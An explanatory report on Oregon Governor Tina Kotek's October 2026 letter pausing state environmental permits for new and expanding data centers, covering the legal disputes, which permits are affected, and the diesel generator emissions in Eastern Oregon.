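# Oregon Governor Tina Kotek's October 2026 pause on data center permits

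## Oregon's data centers and the events that led to the pause

On October 9, 2026, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek directed the state Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which issues air and water pollution permits, to stop issuing them for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. Companies cannot build most large data centers without those permits. As of early December 2026, the pause is still in force. The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County, in the northeast of the state, asked a circuit court on November 11 to order DEQ to resume permitting, but no ruling has been reported. An advisory committee that Kotek set up in January 2026 gave her its final report on December 2. The Legislature, which could replace the pause with a law, convenes in January 2027.

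No Oregon statute forbids building a data center, and neither does Kotek's letter to DEQ. The trade publication DCD, in *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*, called the result a "de facto data center moratorium", meaning a halt caused by withholding something builders need. The distinction matters because Kotek had repeatedly insisted that she lacked the power to order a statewide moratorium without the Legislature, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026).

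### What a data center takes in and gives off

A data center is a building full of computer servers that run online services and AI systems. It has its own power and cooling systems and backup generators. Bank records, stored photos, online shopping, search and streaming all depend on data centers. The biggest, called hyperscale data centers, are often campuses of several buildings run by one company, such as Amazon, Google or Meta.

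Electricity is a data center's main input. Servers turn nearly all of it into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.3, every 100 watts of computing needs another 30 for cooling and other overhead. Oregon's average PUE has improved over the years, but growth in the size of facilities has outweighed the savings. In *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry*, a July slide deck of preliminary results for the governor's advisory committee, Wirkkala and Ferreira (2026) put the average computing power of facilities from 2021–2025 at more than three times that of facilities from 2010–2015. Planned hyperscale facilities average 47.6 megawatts, compared with 0.2 for small telecommunications sites. They estimate statewide data center demand at 14.0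 terawatt-hours in 2025, rising to 24.8 by 2030.

Water carries away much of the heat. A large data center can consume up to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people, according to a letter from the office of U.S. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon. When a cooling system evaporates water, the dissolved salts stay behind, so the used cooling water can contain contaminants at higher concentrations than the supply. That worries people around Boardman, in Morrow County, where nitrate has long contaminated the groundwater. The used water often goes to a city or port for treatment, so the pause affects some public wastewater permits as well as the companies' own. Cutting water use on site can raise electricity use, and some power plants need cooling water too.

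Land is the third input. The project that caused an uproar in Salem, the state capital, would have covered 75 acres. Data centers east of the Cascade mountains already have 15.7 million square feet of building space, which an economist who briefed lawmakers in September compared to 270 football fields.

Data centers also pollute the air. To keep running when the grid fails, they have rows of large diesel generators, which emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, fine particles and other pollutants. A data center needs its main air permit, the Air Contaminant Discharge Permit, because of these generators. In a DEQ presentation, *Data Center Air Quality Permitting*, Loyd (2026) counted 2,482 large generators at Oregon data centers, with a combined capacity of 6,328 megawatts. In 2012 the permitted capacity was 135 megawatts.

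The generators seldom run. Operators typically test each one for half an hour every two weeks, or 13 hours a year, and add an annual test under load. An Amazon manager gave lawmakers a similar figure in September, about 12 hours a year. Jim Doherty, a rancher and former Morrow County commissioner, told Sierra (2026, *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*) that he believed Amazon ran its generators far more than that.

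AI has changed the scale of Oregon's data center industry, but the industry predates it. *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026), the full September study behind the July slides, describes AI as the latest phase of a business that grew through cloud computing, finance and online retail. According to the study, AI can require specialized hardware and a great deal of electricity. AI's share of Oregon's load is harder to establish. When a legislator asked about AI in September, an Amazon manager replied that the company was in Eastern Oregon before the generative AI boom, and would not comment on how many of the state's data centers were dedicated to AI.

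### How many there are, and where

Counts of Oregon's data centers vary. *Oregon Gov. Kotek to create statewide data center advisory committee* (Samayoa, 2026) gave the number as 121 in January, and *As Oregon cities buck data centers* (VanderHart, 2026) gave it as roughly 125 in August. The September study by Wirkkala and colleagues, which uses a commercial S&P database, lists 111 facilities in operation and another 32 planned or under construction. DEQ counts 39 data centers in the state.

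The estimates differ mostly because sources count different things. The S&P figure rises above 140 when planned sites are added to working ones. DEQ's figure is lower because Loyd counts campuses that hold an air permit, and a campus may contain four or more buildings. In Hillsboro, a city west of Portland, DEQ counts 16 permitted campuses, while the website Data Center Maps lists 35 data centers. DEQ also counts 16 campuses around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla, an area where Sierra reports more than 50 data centers. Of the remaining permitted campuses, three are in The Dalles, on the Columbia River, and four are around Bend and Prineville in central Oregon.

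The DEQ figure is the closest measure of what the pause covers, because the agency sets emission limits for a whole site. It does not measure how much computing the state hosts. Oregon also has no official register that would settle the matter, and the Oregon Department of Energy was still developing its own map of data center locations in early 2026.

There is less dispute about where the facilities are. Wirkkala and colleagues found that four counties (Washington, Morrow, Umatilla and Crook) hold about 81 percent of the operating facilities and more than 92 percent of the building space. Of the 111 facilities, 67 are hyperscale, and all of those are in Eastern Oregon, which the study defines as everything from The Dalles and Prineville eastward. S&P labels a facility hyperscale based on how it operates and who develops it, with no fixed threshold of size or power, so another database could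 reasonably have a different number. In November, Nanguneri (2026) reported in *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one other state* that a Harvard study ranked only Virginia ahead of Oregon in the number of hyperscale data centers.

The data centers that companies plan to build look different from the existing ones. Of the 32 facilities in the pipeline, 19 are wholesale data centers, whose owners lease large blocks of space and power to major tenants. Nearly three quarters of the planned floor space is west of the Cascades, most of it in Washington County, around Hillsboro. The loudest objections to the pause have come from east of the mountains. Rural leaders there said that the governor had blindsided them, while Hillsboro was moving in a different direction, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions*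 (2026). Part of the reason is that a data center can be a large part of the tax base in Morrow County, whereas it is one employer among many in the Portland suburbs.

### Why the companies came

Oregon has attracted large data centers for more than 20 years. The Corvallis Advocate attributes this to the state's lack of a sales tax, moderate climate, relatively cheap electricity and generous property tax incentives for industry. Servers are expensive and wear out or become outdated within a few years, so companies save on sales tax each time they replace them. The moderate climate reduces the need for cooling, and cheap electricity lowers the cost of the cooling they still need.

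The property tax incentives come largely through enterprise zones, where state law lets local governments temporarily exempt new industrial investment from property tax. The exemption is a large concession for data centers because their contents may be worth more than the buildings. DWT's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), a law firm briefing, put the industry's total savings from state tax breaks at more than $450 million a year.

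### Who is involved

- Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, ordered the pause while running for reelection. Earlier in the year she had pushed a bill to widen property tax breaks for large projects.
- DEQ, under its director Leah Feldon, processes the permits and carries out the pause.
- The Environmental Quality Commission, a board that the governor appoints, adopts the rules that DEQ applies.
- The Public Utility Commission regulates the rates of private electric utilities. It also applies the POWER Act of 2025, which puts data centers and other large-load customers in a class of their own so that they pay their share of the system's costs.
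- The Legislature can write a moratorium, or conditions for building, into law.
- The Data Center Advisory Committee has seven members and advises the governor. One of them, Dan Dorran, chairs the board of commissioners of Umatilla County, which is now in court against the pause.
- Amazon began building in Morrow and Umatilla counties 15 years ago and is the dominant company there. It says the pause will cost Oregon thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in planned investment.
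- Oregon Rural Action, a nonprofit based in La Grande, in the northeast of the state, wants a three-year statewide moratorium. It obtained the governor's letter and made it public.

### From a study committee to a halt

On January 20, Kotek announced the advisory committee, with a report due by October, and signaled that she preferred to wait for its recommendations before regulating. According to the State of Oregon's *Governor Kotek Convenes Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee*, the committee was to help the state take advantage of data centers as an economic opportunity while keeping utility costs and environmental impacts sustainable, an assignment that did not suggest a freeze.

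In February, during the debate over her tax bill, Kotek first refused to exclude data centers from the wider tax breaks, then agreed to block them for a year. VanderHart (2026), citing The Oregonian, notes that tech companies got around the block by applying before it took effect. By July 2 Kotek's tone had changed. She said Oregon "needs to stop being a cheap date," but refused to offer specifics before the committee had finished (VanderHart, 2026).

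In late July, the Hillsboro City Council blocked new data centers for 120 days, with 24 hours' notice. The city had hosted data centers for more than a decade. In Salem, residents objected to a California company's plan to build a data center partly on state-owned land, and Kotek cancelled the sale of that land on July 30.

On September 8, Kotek went further and declared her support for a moratorium at a rally of roughly 100 people outside the Capitol, though she did not endorse the three years that the demonstrators wanted, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Kotek Pauses Data Centers on State Land* (2026). The same day, she directed all state agencies to stop approving requests for state property tied to data centers. The pause covers leases, easements, sales and similar transactions through July 1, 2027, according to Porter's *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until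 2027* (2026).

This was a weak limit on construction. Morrow County's planner did not think any data center planned in the county involved state land, and the chair of its board of commissioners told Sierra that decisions about private property belonged to local governments. The governor's office later said that no state agency was considering a data center on state property. Meanwhile, Amazon was proceeding with another project near Boardman, and DEQ had just opened public comment on the project's draft air permit.

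Through permits, Kotek could affect projects on private land, which she could not do through property transactions. Her October 9 letter responded to an update from DEQ on how it processes air permits, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). In the letter, she said she wanted time to "evaluate and digest" the committee's coming recommendations and to leave room for reforms in the 2027 session. The committee was already running late. It had released its preliminary learnings and questions on September 10 and was taking public comment on them until October 24, so a final report in October was unlikely.

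Oregon Rural Action circulated the letter on October 13, the day of Kotek's last debate with her Republican opponent, state Senator Christine Drazan. Kotek herself did not announce it. Opponents of the pause have emphasized how sudden it was, and an Amazon vice president complained that it came "without meaningful stakeholder engagement." That complaint is fair about the letter but harder to support about the direction of policy. In a little over ten weeks, Kotek had moved from one parcel in Salem to all state land and then to the permits that private builders need, and had publicly called for a moratorium in the meantime.

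The City of Umatilla declared an emergency on October 20 over the "financial loss" it expected. In a November 11 petition, the city and Umatilla County argue that Kotek overstepped her authority, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek's data center pause* (2026). The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee issued its final report on December 2 (State of Oregon, *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee*). Its recommendations include halving future tax breaks, but they are not binding until lawmakers act (McNamara, 2026, *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half*). Kotek has promised a bill of her own. By November 29, she had released no details, and more than a dozen legislators had drafted or backed competing plans, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers* (2026).

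| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20 | Kotek announces the Data Center Advisory Committee |
| July 30 | Kotek cancels the sale of state land for a data center in Salem |
| September 8 | Kotek orders the state-land pause and declares support for a moratorium |
| October 9 | Kotek sends DEQ the letter that begins the permit pause |
| October 13 | Oregon Rural Action makes the letter public |
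| October 20 | The City of Umatilla declares an emergency over expected financial loss |
| November 3 | Oregon votes for governor, with Kotek and Drazan as the main candidates |
| November 11 | The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County petition a circuit court to restart permitting |
| December 2 | The advisory committee submits its final report to the governor |

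## What the governor's letter tells the regulator to stop

In her October 9 letter, Kotek told DEQ director Leah Feldon to pause permits for new or expanding data centers and to stop processing applications from cities and counties to renew or modify wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. Whether the pause stops a project depends on what the project still needs from DEQ.

### The permits on the list

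McNamara (2026), in *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line*, lists four kinds of permit that Kotek specified:

- The Air Contaminant Discharge Permit, the main air permit for data centers. It covers both construction and operation at smaller sources of air pollution. About 2,500 sources in Oregon have one.
- The Title V permit, a federal operating permit for major sources of air pollution. About 100 sites have one, including pulp and paper mills, power plants and heavy manufacturers.
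- The National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) permit, which the federal Clean Water Act requires for discharges into rivers and other surface water.
- The Water Pollution Control Facilities (WPCF) permit, a state permit for wastewater that goes onto or into the ground instead.

The counts of air permits come from a November 2025 presentation to a House committee. McNamara gets the names of the two water permits slightly wrong, which matters to anyone searching DEQ's records. *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers* (Kucinski, 2026), a DEQ briefing for the advisory committee, describes the framework behind the permits.

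Accounts differ on which DEQ permits the pause covers. In October OPB reported that the instruction covered "all" of DEQ's air and water pollution permits for such projects. The governor's office later told OPB that she had paused "certain air and water permits within the agency's administrative authority." The two accounts are compatible if "certain" refers to the four kinds on McNamara's list, which include the main permits a large data center needs from DEQ.

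Kotek wrote only to DEQ, so counties can still decide zoning applications and issue building permits, and utilities can still negotiate power connections. A developer can therefore keep preparing a project during the pause, but may spend money on a site that never gets its air permit.

### City and county wastewater permits

Kotek had a practical reason to deal with cities and counties separately. When a data center sends its used cooling water to a public treatment system, the city holds the DEQ permit, not the company. If the pause had covered only the companies' own permits, a developer could have avoided the pause's water portion by connecting to the city's treatment system.

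As OPB describes it, this instruction explicitly covers renewals as well as modifications, but only if the application is meant to accommodate data centers. That condition could be hard to apply, because a city's treatment plant also serves homes and other businesses, and its permit expires whether or not it serves a data center. If the city already treats a data center's cooling water and applies for a routine renewal, DEQ has to decide whether the renewal "accommodates" that data center or only continues an arrangement that predates the letter. McNamara's shorter description, wastewater permits "for data centers," could cover more renewals than OPB's.

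Ports are another uncertain case because some treat data center water, but OPB mentions only cities and counties. DEQ might still hold back a port's permit under the main instruction if it considers the permit necessary to operate a new data center.

### The end date and the stated purpose

The permit pause lasts until July 1, 2027, just under nine months from the date of the letter. The state-land pause has the same end date but can end sooner if the governor's office or the Legislature takes statewide action, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. OPB and McNamara report only the end date for the permit pause. Kotek started it with a letter, so she could presumably shorten or extend it with another one.

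Kotek wrote that the "time limited pause" would let her study the advisory committee's recommendations and "provide space for policy and/or regulatory reforms" that the Legislature might consider in 2027 with her support.

These are reasons for wanting time. In that sentence, Kotek did not claim that any pending application was deficient, that DEQ's permit conditions were too weak, or that pollution from data centers had worsened. She has complained more broadly elsewhere, notably about the industry's demand for water and other resources. The distinction matters to anyone contesting the pause, because DEQ normally decides whether an application meets pollution standards, and wanting a better law next year doesn't affect whether it does.

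Kotek had used the same reasoning in August, when she backed city and county moratoriums until the committee's findings were in and the Legislature could consider a new legal framework, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*. By October, she had given the job of pausing to DEQ, on much the same timetable.

One of the two reasons for the pause mostly stopped applying on December 2, when Kotek received the committee's recommendations. The remaining reason to keep the pause until July is the legislative session. Kaleb Lay, policy director of Oregon Rural Action, had expected from the start that development would stop until lawmakers could act in the first half of 2027.

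### The DEQ update that prompted the letter

Kotek was replying to a document that DEQ had produced three days earlier, on October 6. OPB published the document with her letter, under the file name "DEQPermittingImprovements," and described it as an update on the agency's air pollution permitting process. OPB's story does not describe what the update proposed.

In the November 2025 presentation, DEQ's aims for improvement were "timeliness, transparency and consistency." The measures included an online permitting system, new permit teams and a standard template for data center permits. DEQ had also lengthened certain permits from five years to ten.

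Oregon DEQ also offered a simpler application to companies that fitted their data centers' diesel generators with pollution controls that cut emissions to Tier 4, a strict federal standard. These companies could skip a detailed assessment of health risks from toxic pollutants. They could also skip computer modeling of how exhaust would spread from their site, which DEQ otherwise uses to check compliance with short-term air quality limits. DEQ believed that these permits would protect public health and reduce emissions.

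Kotek halted data center permits in a reply to an agency that had been trying to issue them more efficiently. The reporting does not establish that the prospect of faster permits alarmed her. The agency's update concerned air permits, but she paused water permits too. She had publicly supported a moratorium for a month by then, so the update may have been more the occasion for her letter than its cause.

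### A letter of direction

News outlets have described Kotek's act differently. DCD wrote in its headline that she "asks" DEQ to pause permits. OPB first wrote that she "directed" the agency, and a month later that she had "ordered" the pause. News From The States also called it an order in *Oregon governor orders pause on environmental permits* (2026). Kotek's office uses "directed."

"Directed" is more accurate than "asked" or "ordered." "Asked" is too weak because DEQ does not treat the letter as optional. Antony Sparrow, a DEQ spokesperson, told OPB that regulators follow the governor's order once a draft permit reaches the public comment stage. "Ordered" describes the effect, but readers may take it to mean an executive order, a more formal instrument. Kotek did sign an executive order on October 13, the day the letter became public, but it was about reducing health care costs.

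Kotek's September pause on considering state land for data centers also came in a letter. Her chief of staff, Emerald Bogue, told agency heads to stop work immediately and report any pending requests by September 14, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed a similar pause more formally, through Executive Order No. 62, which applies to projects that use more than 50 megawatts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a law firm briefing.

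Kotek's letter is not a rule. The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County point out in their petition that she did not amend, suspend or repeal any DEQ rules. The permit standards are therefore the same as they were before October 9, but DEQ will not finish processing even an application that meets them. The court is being asked to decide whether a governor can stop that processing by letter.

The informal approach also leaves DEQ to settle practical questions case by case. A rule or a detailed executive order can define its terms and provide for exceptions. Neither OPB nor McNamara mentions a definition of "data center" in Kotek's letter, a minimum size, or a way for a company to request an exemption. A company that disagrees with DEQ therefore has little text to cite.

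### Whether "de facto moratorium" is the right label

Kotek's office announced in August that the state "lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium." Two months later, OPB wrote that the permit pause "amounts to" one. That description is right for most large new data centers but wrong for projects that already have permits, and it is doubtful for some cases in between.

The pause most clearly applies to a new hyperscale campus on private land, which needs an air permit for its generators. DEQ will not issue one before July. When Kotek wrote, DEQ was already reviewing an air permit for Amazon's proposed facility in Boardman. Residents had sent DEQ dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing, and 700 people had signed a petition for one, according to Oregon Rural Action. The group said the pause "could" affect the project, because approval was up to Feldon. But DEQ had already opened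 public comment on the draft permit, and Sparrow said work stops at that point, so the permit should be on hold.

The pause also covers expansions, though less clearly. OPB says it applies to "new or expanding" data centers. McNamara also mentions expansions in her opening sentence, but her summary of the permit list refers only to "new Data Center facilities." A new building with its own generators on an existing campus would probably count under either wording. But emission limits apply to a whole site, so a company with room under its existing limits might be able to add servers without applying for anything, and Kotek's letter gives DEQ no evident way to stop that.

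A project that already has all its permits can go ahead. Kotek told DEQ to stop issuing permits, and nothing in the accounts of her letter indicates that she told it to revoke any. The pause could delay a project that has only some of its permits. For example, a company might have its air permit but depend on a city that still needs a change to the city's own wastewater permit. A data center large enough to count as a major source of air pollution might have permission to build but still need a Title V permit to operate. McNamara's summary covers permits for "construction and/or operation," so the pause could delay such a project even after construction has begun.

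The pause affects a small server building only if the building needs a DEQ permit. Kotek apparently set no minimum size, but DEQ has little to withhold if a building has too few generators to require an air permit and sends its wastewater to an existing sewer. Construction runoff may be an exception, because builders in Oregon generally need coverage under an NPDES stormwater permit if they disturb an acre or more of ground. Read literally, a pause on NPDES permits relevant to construction would include that coverage and stop some small projects that need no air permit. It is unclear whether Kotek intended this. The missing definition of "data center" also matters here, since hospitals, universities and banks may have both server rooms and backup generators.

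New York's threshold avoids most of these problems with small buildings, but it would suit Oregon poorly. Wirkkala and Ferreira put the average hyperscale facility planned in Oregon at just under 50 megawatts, so the same threshold would fall near the middle of the range and give developers a reason to design projects just below it.

The pause does not appear to apply to a data center that is already running and needs to renew its own permit without changing anything, because it is neither new nor expanding. Kotek specifically included renewals in her other instruction, which concerns cities and counties, but no account says she did so for the companies' own permits, which supports this reading. A company that uses its renewal to add generators would be expanding, and DEQ could reasonably hold back at least that part of the application.

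Even if DEQ did delay ordinary renewals, few data centers would have to shut down. Under Oregon's administrative procedures law, a permit generally stays valid past its expiry date if the holder applied for renewal on time. Few permits are likely to come up for renewal during the pause, too. If the 39 campuses' air permits all had five-year terms and evenly spread expiry dates, about six would come up. With ten-year terms, about three would.

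Davis Wright Tremaine objected to the word "moratorium" in New York for similar reasons. The firm says Hochul's order is not a blanket ban and that its effect on a project depends largely on which approvals the project needs. The same is true in Oregon. A company assessing its position should start by listing the DEQ permits it has, those it still needs, and those its city or port needs on its behalf.

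### How the letter became public

Kotek issued press releases on local moratoriums in August and on state land in September, but none on the October letter. In the days after she sent it, she used her official channels to promote her support for immigrant communities and her executive order on health care, according to an Oregon Capital Chronicle story republished by The Corvallis Advocate.

Oregon Rural Action broke the news by email on Tuesday, October 13. The Capital Chronicle reported it that day and linked to a copy of the letter. After reporters knew about the documents, Kotek's office gave OPB the letter and DEQ's update, and OPB published both.

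Kotek's reason for staying quiet is unclear. For more than two months, she had declined every request from the Capital Chronicle for an interview about data centers. She may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to the subject before an upcoming debate, since Drazan had repeatedly attacked her for supporting tax breaks for the industry. But she had little reason to hide the pause from voters. In a poll for OPB, nearly two thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban on data centers, and Drazan also supported a moratorium.

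## How an air permit is processed and where the pause stops it

Most of DEQ's work on air permits continues during the pause. Staff still review companies' applications and write draft permits. They stop only at the public comment stage, DEQ spokesperson Sparrow told OPB. How much time a project loses therefore depends on how far along its application was when the pause began.

### Why a data center needs an air permit

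When the grid fails, batteries keep a large data center running for about ten minutes. Diesel generators the size of train cars then take over. Hospitals and supermarkets have diesel backup too, but far less of it. The generators at Amazon's 14 data centers around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla can produce about 3,700 megawatts, while those at OHSU, Oregon's public academic hospital system, can produce 18, according to *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon’s air quality* (Ehrlich, 2026).

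Oregon's air rules list "categorically insignificant activities," which are too minor to matter for most permitting purposes. According to Oregon DEQ's *Emergency generators and pumps*, the agency proposed to change how the list treats emergency engines and to create a new permit category, partly because companies were building data centers with so much backup capacity.

That capacity rose almost twelvefold between 2012 and 2018, to 1,586 megawatts, and then quadrupled to 6,328 megawatts by July 2026, according to Loyd. The July total averages about 2.55 megawatts per large generator. Wirkkala and Ferreira's estimate of the data centers' electricity demand in 2025 works out to an average of about 1,600 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the backup capacity. Companies install spare generators in case some fail to start, and they may also have permits for buildings they haven't finished or filled.

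### From application to draft permit

A new data center needs a Standard Air Contaminant Discharge Permit. The company applies through DEQ's online system and submits an inventory of its expected emissions. Its consultants do much of the technical work, and DEQ checks it.

DEQ limits the whole site's emissions in tons per year and each generator's emissions in grams per kilowatt-hour. It also limits toxic pollutants. To keep a site within these limits, it restricts how many hours the generators may run, how much fuel they may burn, or both. Regulators call Oregon's data centers "synthetic minor" sources. The data centers could emit enough to count as major sources if they ran their generators without restriction, but they accept enforceable limits that keep each main pollutant under 100 tons a year.

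Consider a campus with 100 generators of 2.55 megawatts each, and assume that they emit 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. That is the federal limit for large engines certified to Tier 2, the standard that most Oregon data centers' generators meet. The federal limit covers nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons together, so the figure for nitrogen oxides alone should be slightly lower. At full power, the campus would emit:

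100 × 2,550 kW × 6.4 g/kWh = 1,632 kg an hour, or about 1.8 short tons

In 13 hours of testing a year, that adds up to about 23 short tons, though actual emissions are probably lower because operators usually test at low power. Federal rules let emergency generators run for up to 100 hours a year for testing, maintenance and other non-emergency purposes. If the campus used all 100 hours, it would emit about 180 tons. It would reach the 100-ton threshold after about 56 hours, which explains why most Oregon permits set tighter limits than the federal rules. The size of the campus is realistic. In a filing with DEQ, Amazon Data Services described a Boardman campus with permission for 112 generators and about 266 megawatts.

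DEQ does not regulate emergency generator use at sites below the major-source threshold, but a site's annual total, including emergencies, must stay under 100 tons. After its 13 hours of tests, the campus in the example could run through about 43 hours of blackout before reaching that limit.

Generators would reach the permitted fuel limit at about the same point. Permits allow each campus around 700,000 gallons of diesel a year, according to Ehrlich. At roughly 175 gallons an hour each, 100 generators would burn that in 40 hours. Ali Mirzakhalili, DEQ's air quality administrator, doubted that the allowance would cover a long emergency, but he told Ehrlich that if a data center needed more, "we're not going to stop that." The permit limits would therefore probably not keep the generators from running through a long blackout.

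Loyd found no major sources among Oregon's data centers, so none of them currently needs the Title V permit that Kotek's pause also covers.

Since 2018, a state program called Cleaner Air Oregon has also required companies to assess the health risks from a new data center's toxic air pollutants. The assessment covers people who live, work, study or play nearby, and the company has to reduce any risk that exceeds a legal limit. For example, the developer STACK assessed the risk from 49 generators it planned to install in Hillsboro, and Oregon DEQ approved the result.

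An assessment can take longer than the pause. The program also covers existing facilities, and Oregon DEQ's *Amazon Data Services* lists one of them, PDX-4, an Amazon data center in Boardman with 98 generators. Its assessment lasted from June 2024 to December 2025, according to a letter from DeVita-McBride (2025), the DEQ engineer on the project. It required a model of how the exhaust would disperse. Amazon's consultants submitted their analysis, *Risk Assessment* (Ryder and Nostrand, 2025), in October 2025 and revised it in December. DEQ charged Amazon $11,831 under a fee category for risks that are "not de minimis," meaning more than negligible but not necessarily above a legal limit.

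Since 2021, new data centers have also had to show that they comply with short-term federal air quality standards, because a site could stay within a yearly limit and still heavily pollute the air for an hour. The directive behind this change covers standards measured over one hour and 24 hours, and DEQ was preparing separate guidance for data centers at the time (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). The main concern for data centers' generators is the one-hour standard for nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides. Unless a company qualifies for a simpler route, it may have to model its generator testing schedule to estimate nitrogen dioxide concentrations outside the site's fence.

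DEQ judges compliance on routine operation, not on operation during blackouts. For example, a permit for an Amazon data center in Hermiston regulated emissions during maintenance checks, readiness tests and other approved non-emergency use, according to the Hermiston Herald's *DEQ requests comments on air quality permit for Hermiston data center*.

Once DEQ accepts the studies, its staff can finish the draft permit, which sets limits and requires maintenance, emissions testing, record-keeping and reporting.

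### Where the work stops

Without the pause, DEQ would publish the draft and take comments, usually for about a month. Even modest changes can require this. DEQ invited comments when Amazon asked to replace a single generator at a Boardman data center, according to the East Oregonian's *Oregon DEQ seeks public input on proposed air quality permit*. For its more significant air permits, DEQ generally has to hold a hearing if ten people request one in writing. DEQ then considers the comments, revises the draft if necessary, and issues or denies the permit.

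During the pause, DEQ does not complete these last steps. It is unclear from Sparrow's account whether DEQ would hold back a finished draft or publish it, take comments and then stop. The second approach would save a company about a month when the pause ends.

Either way, the pause delays a company by roughly the time between the day its draft is ready and July 1, 2027. A draft ready on October 9 is delayed almost nine months, and one ready in April less than three. An application that DEQ is still reviewing in July is not delayed, unless staff have worked on it more slowly because of the pause. The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County have asked a judge to restart processing, but DEQ has continued most of the processing for air permits.

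DEQ was slow even before the pause, so the pause may add little delay for many recent applications. According to *HB 4102* (2026), a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. April Dobson for a bill to speed up permitting, applicants often wait more than 18 months for air and water permits. The figure comes from the bill's supporters and covers all industries. If it holds for data centers, a company that applied on the day of Kotek's letter would have waited until at least April 2028 even without the pause, which is due to end nine months earlier.

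To shorten these waits, DEQ gives priority to new permits and major modifications, according to its *Oregon’s Air Quality Permitting Program*. It also launched a new air permitting team in August 2025, according to its *Director’s Report* (2025). If these measures work, more drafts will be ready before July, and the pause will delay more companies.

The table gives rough dates for permit decisions if the pause ends on schedule and lawmakers don't change the permit rules. The dates are estimates and don't come from DEQ.

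| Stage on July 1, 2027 | What remains | Likely earliest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period already over | A hearing if DEQ owes one, review of comments, decision | July to September 2027 |
| Draft finished but not published | About a month of public comment, then the same steps | August to October 2027 |
| Application under review or draft unfinished | Most of the process | About when it would have come without the pause |

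Two things could delay decisions. DEQ might have to publish several drafts at once and hold hearings on them with the same staff. A new law could make finished drafts obsolete. If legislators required pollution controls on generators, for example, DEQ would have to redo any draft that allowed generators without them.

### The Boardman application

Amazon's proposed hyperscale data center in Boardman is the clearest test of how the pause works. DEQ opened public comment on the project's draft air permit in early September, according to Sierra. If the comment period lasted the usual month, it ended around the time Kotek sent her letter.

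The draft permit may be for PDX 154, a campus just east of Boardman Airport with 816,000 square feet of buildings. Beaver (2026) reported that Morrow County's planning commission approved Amazon's land use application for it on March 31. News reports on the air permit do not name the project, so the match is unconfirmed.

DEQ would probably have held a hearing next, since Oregon Rural Action reported dozens of requests for one and DEQ's rules generally require ten. The residents wanted to meet in person. DEQ sometimes explains permits online instead. *Coffin Butte Landfill Title V Air Permit Renewal Overview* (Oregon DEQ, 2026), for example, comes from a Zoom webinar that DEQ held in May.

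As of early December, no news outlet has reported a hearing for residents or a decision on Amazon's permit for the generators at its Boardman site, so the application is apparently still on hold. It is further along than those DEQ has not yet put out for comment, so it could be among the first DEQ decides if the pause ends in July or a court lifts it sooner.

Feldon's discretion over the permit is limited because the decision normally depends on whether the application meets the rules. Comments can change the outcome if they identify a mistake in the emissions estimates or a missing permit condition. General opposition to data centers carries less weight at this stage.

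### Air pollution in the Umatilla basin

The strongest evidence of a pollution risk is an estimate by Ehrlich, an OPB reporter, for a blackout that has not happened. If all 14 of Amazon's data centers in the Lower Umatilla Basin lost power at once, their generators would emit about 9 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour. That is as much as 38,000 semi-trucks traveling at 25 to 50 miles per hour, and about twice as much as all the vehicles on Oregon's roads.

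Ehrlich (2026) explained her method in *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*. She used a database of every generator at the 14 sites, built from DEQ permits, but left out the cleaner generators Amazon had installed at four of them. The Better Data Center Project, an advocacy group, and Uptime Institute, a consultancy, then worked out how many generators would run and how hard. She published a figure from the low end of their range. Amazon disputed her early numbers, and she found an error in them herself. Amazon did not challenge the math in the final version.

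Her estimate looks reasonable, even cautious. At 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, 3,700 megawatts of generators at full power would emit about 26 tons an hour, nearly three times her figure. Her figure makes sense if the data centers need only about a third of their backup capacity, which is close to the statewide ratio of electricity use to backup capacity.

Amazon objects to the scenario instead. It told Ehrlich that the entire territory of Umatilla Electric Cooperative, the local utility, had never lost power at once in 89 years. Two weeks later, a wildfire cut power to the entire territory of a neighboring utility, Oregon Trail Electric Cooperative, for about an hour. This shows that such a blackout is possible in the region, but one example does not establish how often to expect it. Ehrlich also cites a Western Electricity Coordinating Council projection of more than 700 hours of potential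 power failures a year in the Pacific Northwest by 2034. That figure is a poor guide to how often all 14 sites would lose power at once, because it covers a large region and utilities short of power usually cut off only some customers at a time.

The estimate of nine tons an hour also measures only the amount of pollution released. The concentration in the air people breathe depends on the wind, the height of the exhaust stacks and the distance to the nearest homes, and calculating it would require modeling all the sites together. DEQ had not done this as of July, although Mirzakhalili expected the cumulative impact of a widespread blackout to be "incredibly high." Washington's regulators already track and model diesel pollution in areas with many data centers.

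Even full modeling might not show a violation of federal law, because the one-hour nitrogen dioxide standard disregards roughly the seven worst days of each year and averages the results over three years. A blackout could therefore expose people to harmful air for a day or two without the area violating the standard.

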